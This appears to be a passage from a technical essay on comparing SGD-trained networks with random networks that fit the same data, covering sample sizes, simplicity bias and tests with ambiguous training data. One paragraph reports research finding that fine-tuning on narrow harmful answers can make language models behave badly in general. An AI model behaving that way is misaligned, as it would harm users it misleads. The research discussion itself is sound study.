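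Log ratios can also be used to test the effect of changing the architecture. If training samples uniformly over weights, a change that makes a function ten times as likely under the posterior must also make training return it ten times as often, so its log ratio stays at zero. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a convolutional network for clothing images. With Adam, the average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The probability of the most likely function with one error rose both under the posterior and after training. This shows that a change in architectural bias carries over to trained networks, but not that the two probabilities rose by the same factor.

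### How many runs a comparison needs

The chance that a function of probability p never appears in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

A function with a probability of one in a million therefore needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of appearing even once.

Estimating a log ratio takes more runs, since the function has to appear several times in both samples. If it appears a times in one and b times in the other, and the samples are equally large, the 95% interval for the ratio extends by a factor of about

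e^(1.96 √(1/a + 1/b))

in each direction. Ten appearances in each sample give a factor of 2.4, and 100 in each give 1.3.

Larger test sets soon make this impractical. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. Suppose a labelling of 100 images has probability 1 in 1,000. If errors on different images are independent, extending it to 200 images typically gives a labelling with probability around 1 in a million. Seeing the 100-image labelling takes 3,000 runs, while seeing the 200-image labelling takes three million.

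In an early comparison on Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement between SGD-like training and an approximate posterior, with some scatter. They couldn't tell where the scatter came from, because their estimates for SGD contained sampling error. They also averaged each function's probability over many training sets, which could hide differences between the two probabilities that go in opposite directions for different sets.

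Small samples also exaggerate D. Suppose two methods both choose uniformly from the same million functions, so D is zero. If we draw 1,000 functions from each, the two samples will share about one function, and the estimated D will be about 0.999. To detect this error, researchers can split the runs of a single method in half and compute D between the halves. The distance between two methods is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger than the distance between the halves.

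Grouping functions into a few broad behaviours avoids most of these problems. Suppose the posterior gives behaviour A a probability of 0.9 and SGD gives it 0.7. With n samples from each, the observed difference has a standard error of

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n) = √(0.30 / n).

A test at the 5% level requires the difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So

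n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 / (0.9 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04 ≈ 59.

A slightly more cautious formula gives 62. The number of samples needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks, and telling 0.9 from 0.85 takes about 680 from each method.

Grouping functions can lower D but can't raise it, so if the methods' group frequencies differ, their full distributions differ too. The full distributions may also differ when the group frequencies are equal, because the methods may favour different functions within each group.

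### Training data that two rules fit equally well

Researchers can create clearly separated behaviours by training networks on data where two rules both give the right answer for every example, then testing them on examples where the rules disagree.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. For one feature, a single threshold separates the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so a network needs four thresholds. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label.

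Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy on data without the simple feature, so they were able to learn the complex ones. In images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, four standard image networks also ignored the photograph, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone.

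Relying on the simple feature sometimes reduced accuracy. When noise limited that feature to 95% accuracy, networks trained with SGD still relied on it alone and scored about 95% on test examples, although each complex feature would have allowed 100%. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help.

The networks also had much smaller margins than a network combining all the features would have had. A strong preference for simple features can evidently outweigh any tendency towards wide margins. Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, but their theorem doesn't cover the slow widening of margins under the cross-entropy loss, because it uses the hinge loss, which is zero once every example clears a fixed score. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that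 these early studies relied on partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general definition, and they give a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer.

More recent studies use rules instead of features. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

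All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation examples, but on the new strings most fell into one of two clusters, one for each rule. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and the settings, and nesting was more common with two layers than with three. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others.

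Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay formed an unexpected third cluster. They judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on many training examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A test with ambiguous data therefore needs a category for behaviour that follows neither expected rule.

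English questions provide a similar test. Linguists have long argued that the sentences children hear don't determine the grammar they learn. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* is one of several recent works that use language models to examine this "poverty of the stimulus" argument.

That paper (2026) points out that settling the argument requires a learner that has no built-in bias specific to language but still comes to prefer the grammatical rule.

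In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The cat will sleep" becomes "Will the cat sleep?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main one. For "The cat that can swim will sleep", only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question. The question examples in training fit both rules, although other sentences in the data could favour one of them.

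The researchers trained 80 models from different seeds for each setting. When 90% of the other sentences were chosen to favour the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the test questions, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Even when all the other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some models learned the wrong rule.

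Li and colleagues trained 15 networks per setting. In a comparison with the posterior, a test would detect a difference between proportions of 0.9 and 0.7 only about 30% of the time with 15 samples from each method, and about 90% of the time with 80.

The variety of the training data also affects which rule a model learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models could fit the data either by learning an abstract rule or by remembering which role each word usually played. On a test that reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if each word had always played the same role in training, while models trained with larger vocabularies passed either way.

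More than one behaviour can also fit the data used to fine-tune a language model. A model trained further on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, may learn to give only bad medical advice or to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed obtained the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. The general behaviour may be more common because it takes up more weight space near the original model, or because the optimiser is biased towards it.

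None of these studies appears to compare trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. They show that training produces some rules much more often than others, which contradicts uniform sampling over functions, but they can't show where this bias comes from. Random two-layer transformers that fit the bracket data might follow the nesting rule just as often as trained ones do. Differences between seeds, such as those among the copies of BERT, don't settle this either.

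### A fair comparison with random fitting networks

Training should start from the same distribution over weights that the random sampler draws from. If the distributions differ, a difference in the results may come from the prior rather than the optimiser, or an unsuitable prior could hide a real optimiser bias. Even with a shared distribution, large starting weights can stall SGD and produce a near tie between the methods, as they did in the first LeNet experiments, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several weight scales.

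The optimiser also needs tuning. If it is badly tuned, it may do no better than random sampling, so the two seem to match, or it may do worse and seem to have a harmful bias. Researchers should choose its settings on validation examples, because choosing them on the test examples would favour the trained networks. Peleg and Hein deliberately left out data augmentation, weight decay and elaborate learning-rate schedules. Augmentation changes the training data and weight decay acts like a change of prior, so a study that uses either must also build it into the random sampling.

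Stopping as soon as the network fits can hide a real difference between SGD and random sampling, because some biases act mainly after that point. Training for much longer can create a misleading difference if the trained networks reach a very low loss and the random ones don't. A good study would report results both at the first fit and after a fixed amount of further training, and compare networks at similar loss. For the later stage, one could weight random fitting networks by e^(−loss). Madhow and Wang extend their guarantees for classification to this distribution.

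Mingard and colleagues discard runs that never fit the data, as do Peleg and Hein. This makes little difference if failures are rare. But if half the runs fail, and those runs were moving towards a different rule from the others, the remaining networks are a biased sample of what the optimiser tends to learn. Studies should report how many runs they discard.

When researchers can't use guess and check, they need to test the random sampling method they use instead. A Markov chain that starts at a trained network may stay nearby, making SGD and random sampling falsely appear to match. They may also falsely appear to differ if the chain misses a large region. Pakman and colleagues ran their Wang-Landau walkers until each visit changed an estimate by less than 0.001%, and repeated one of their estimates four times to measure its variation. However, repeated runs can all miss the same region.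 A stronger check would start some chains from trained networks and others from random ones, and compare both with guess and check on a training set small enough for all three.

Finally, experiments should vary network width and the amount of data separately. With plenty of easy data, both methods may return almost the same function every time, so a match is weak evidence that they sample in the same way. With very few examples, they may differ greatly, but the difference would shrink with more data. If a wider network increases SGD's advantage while more data reduces it, changing both together may leave the gap unchanged and hide both effects.

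A small version of this experiment would take little compute. If a random network were equally likely to give each of 16 ambiguous examples either label, finding 59 networks that fit would take about 3.9 million draws. The true number could be higher, since Peleg and Hein note that random networks often give every input the same label, which makes a balanced training set harder to fit. Many rules besides the intended two would also fit 16 examples, so some networks would follow neither. For larger training sets, researchers could use the Wang-Landau method with a test set of only examples on which the two rules disagree. The test score would then show which rule a network follows, and the density of states would give the share of fitting weights that implement each rule. But the walkers would have to cover the whole range of test scores, not just a window of ten percentage points.
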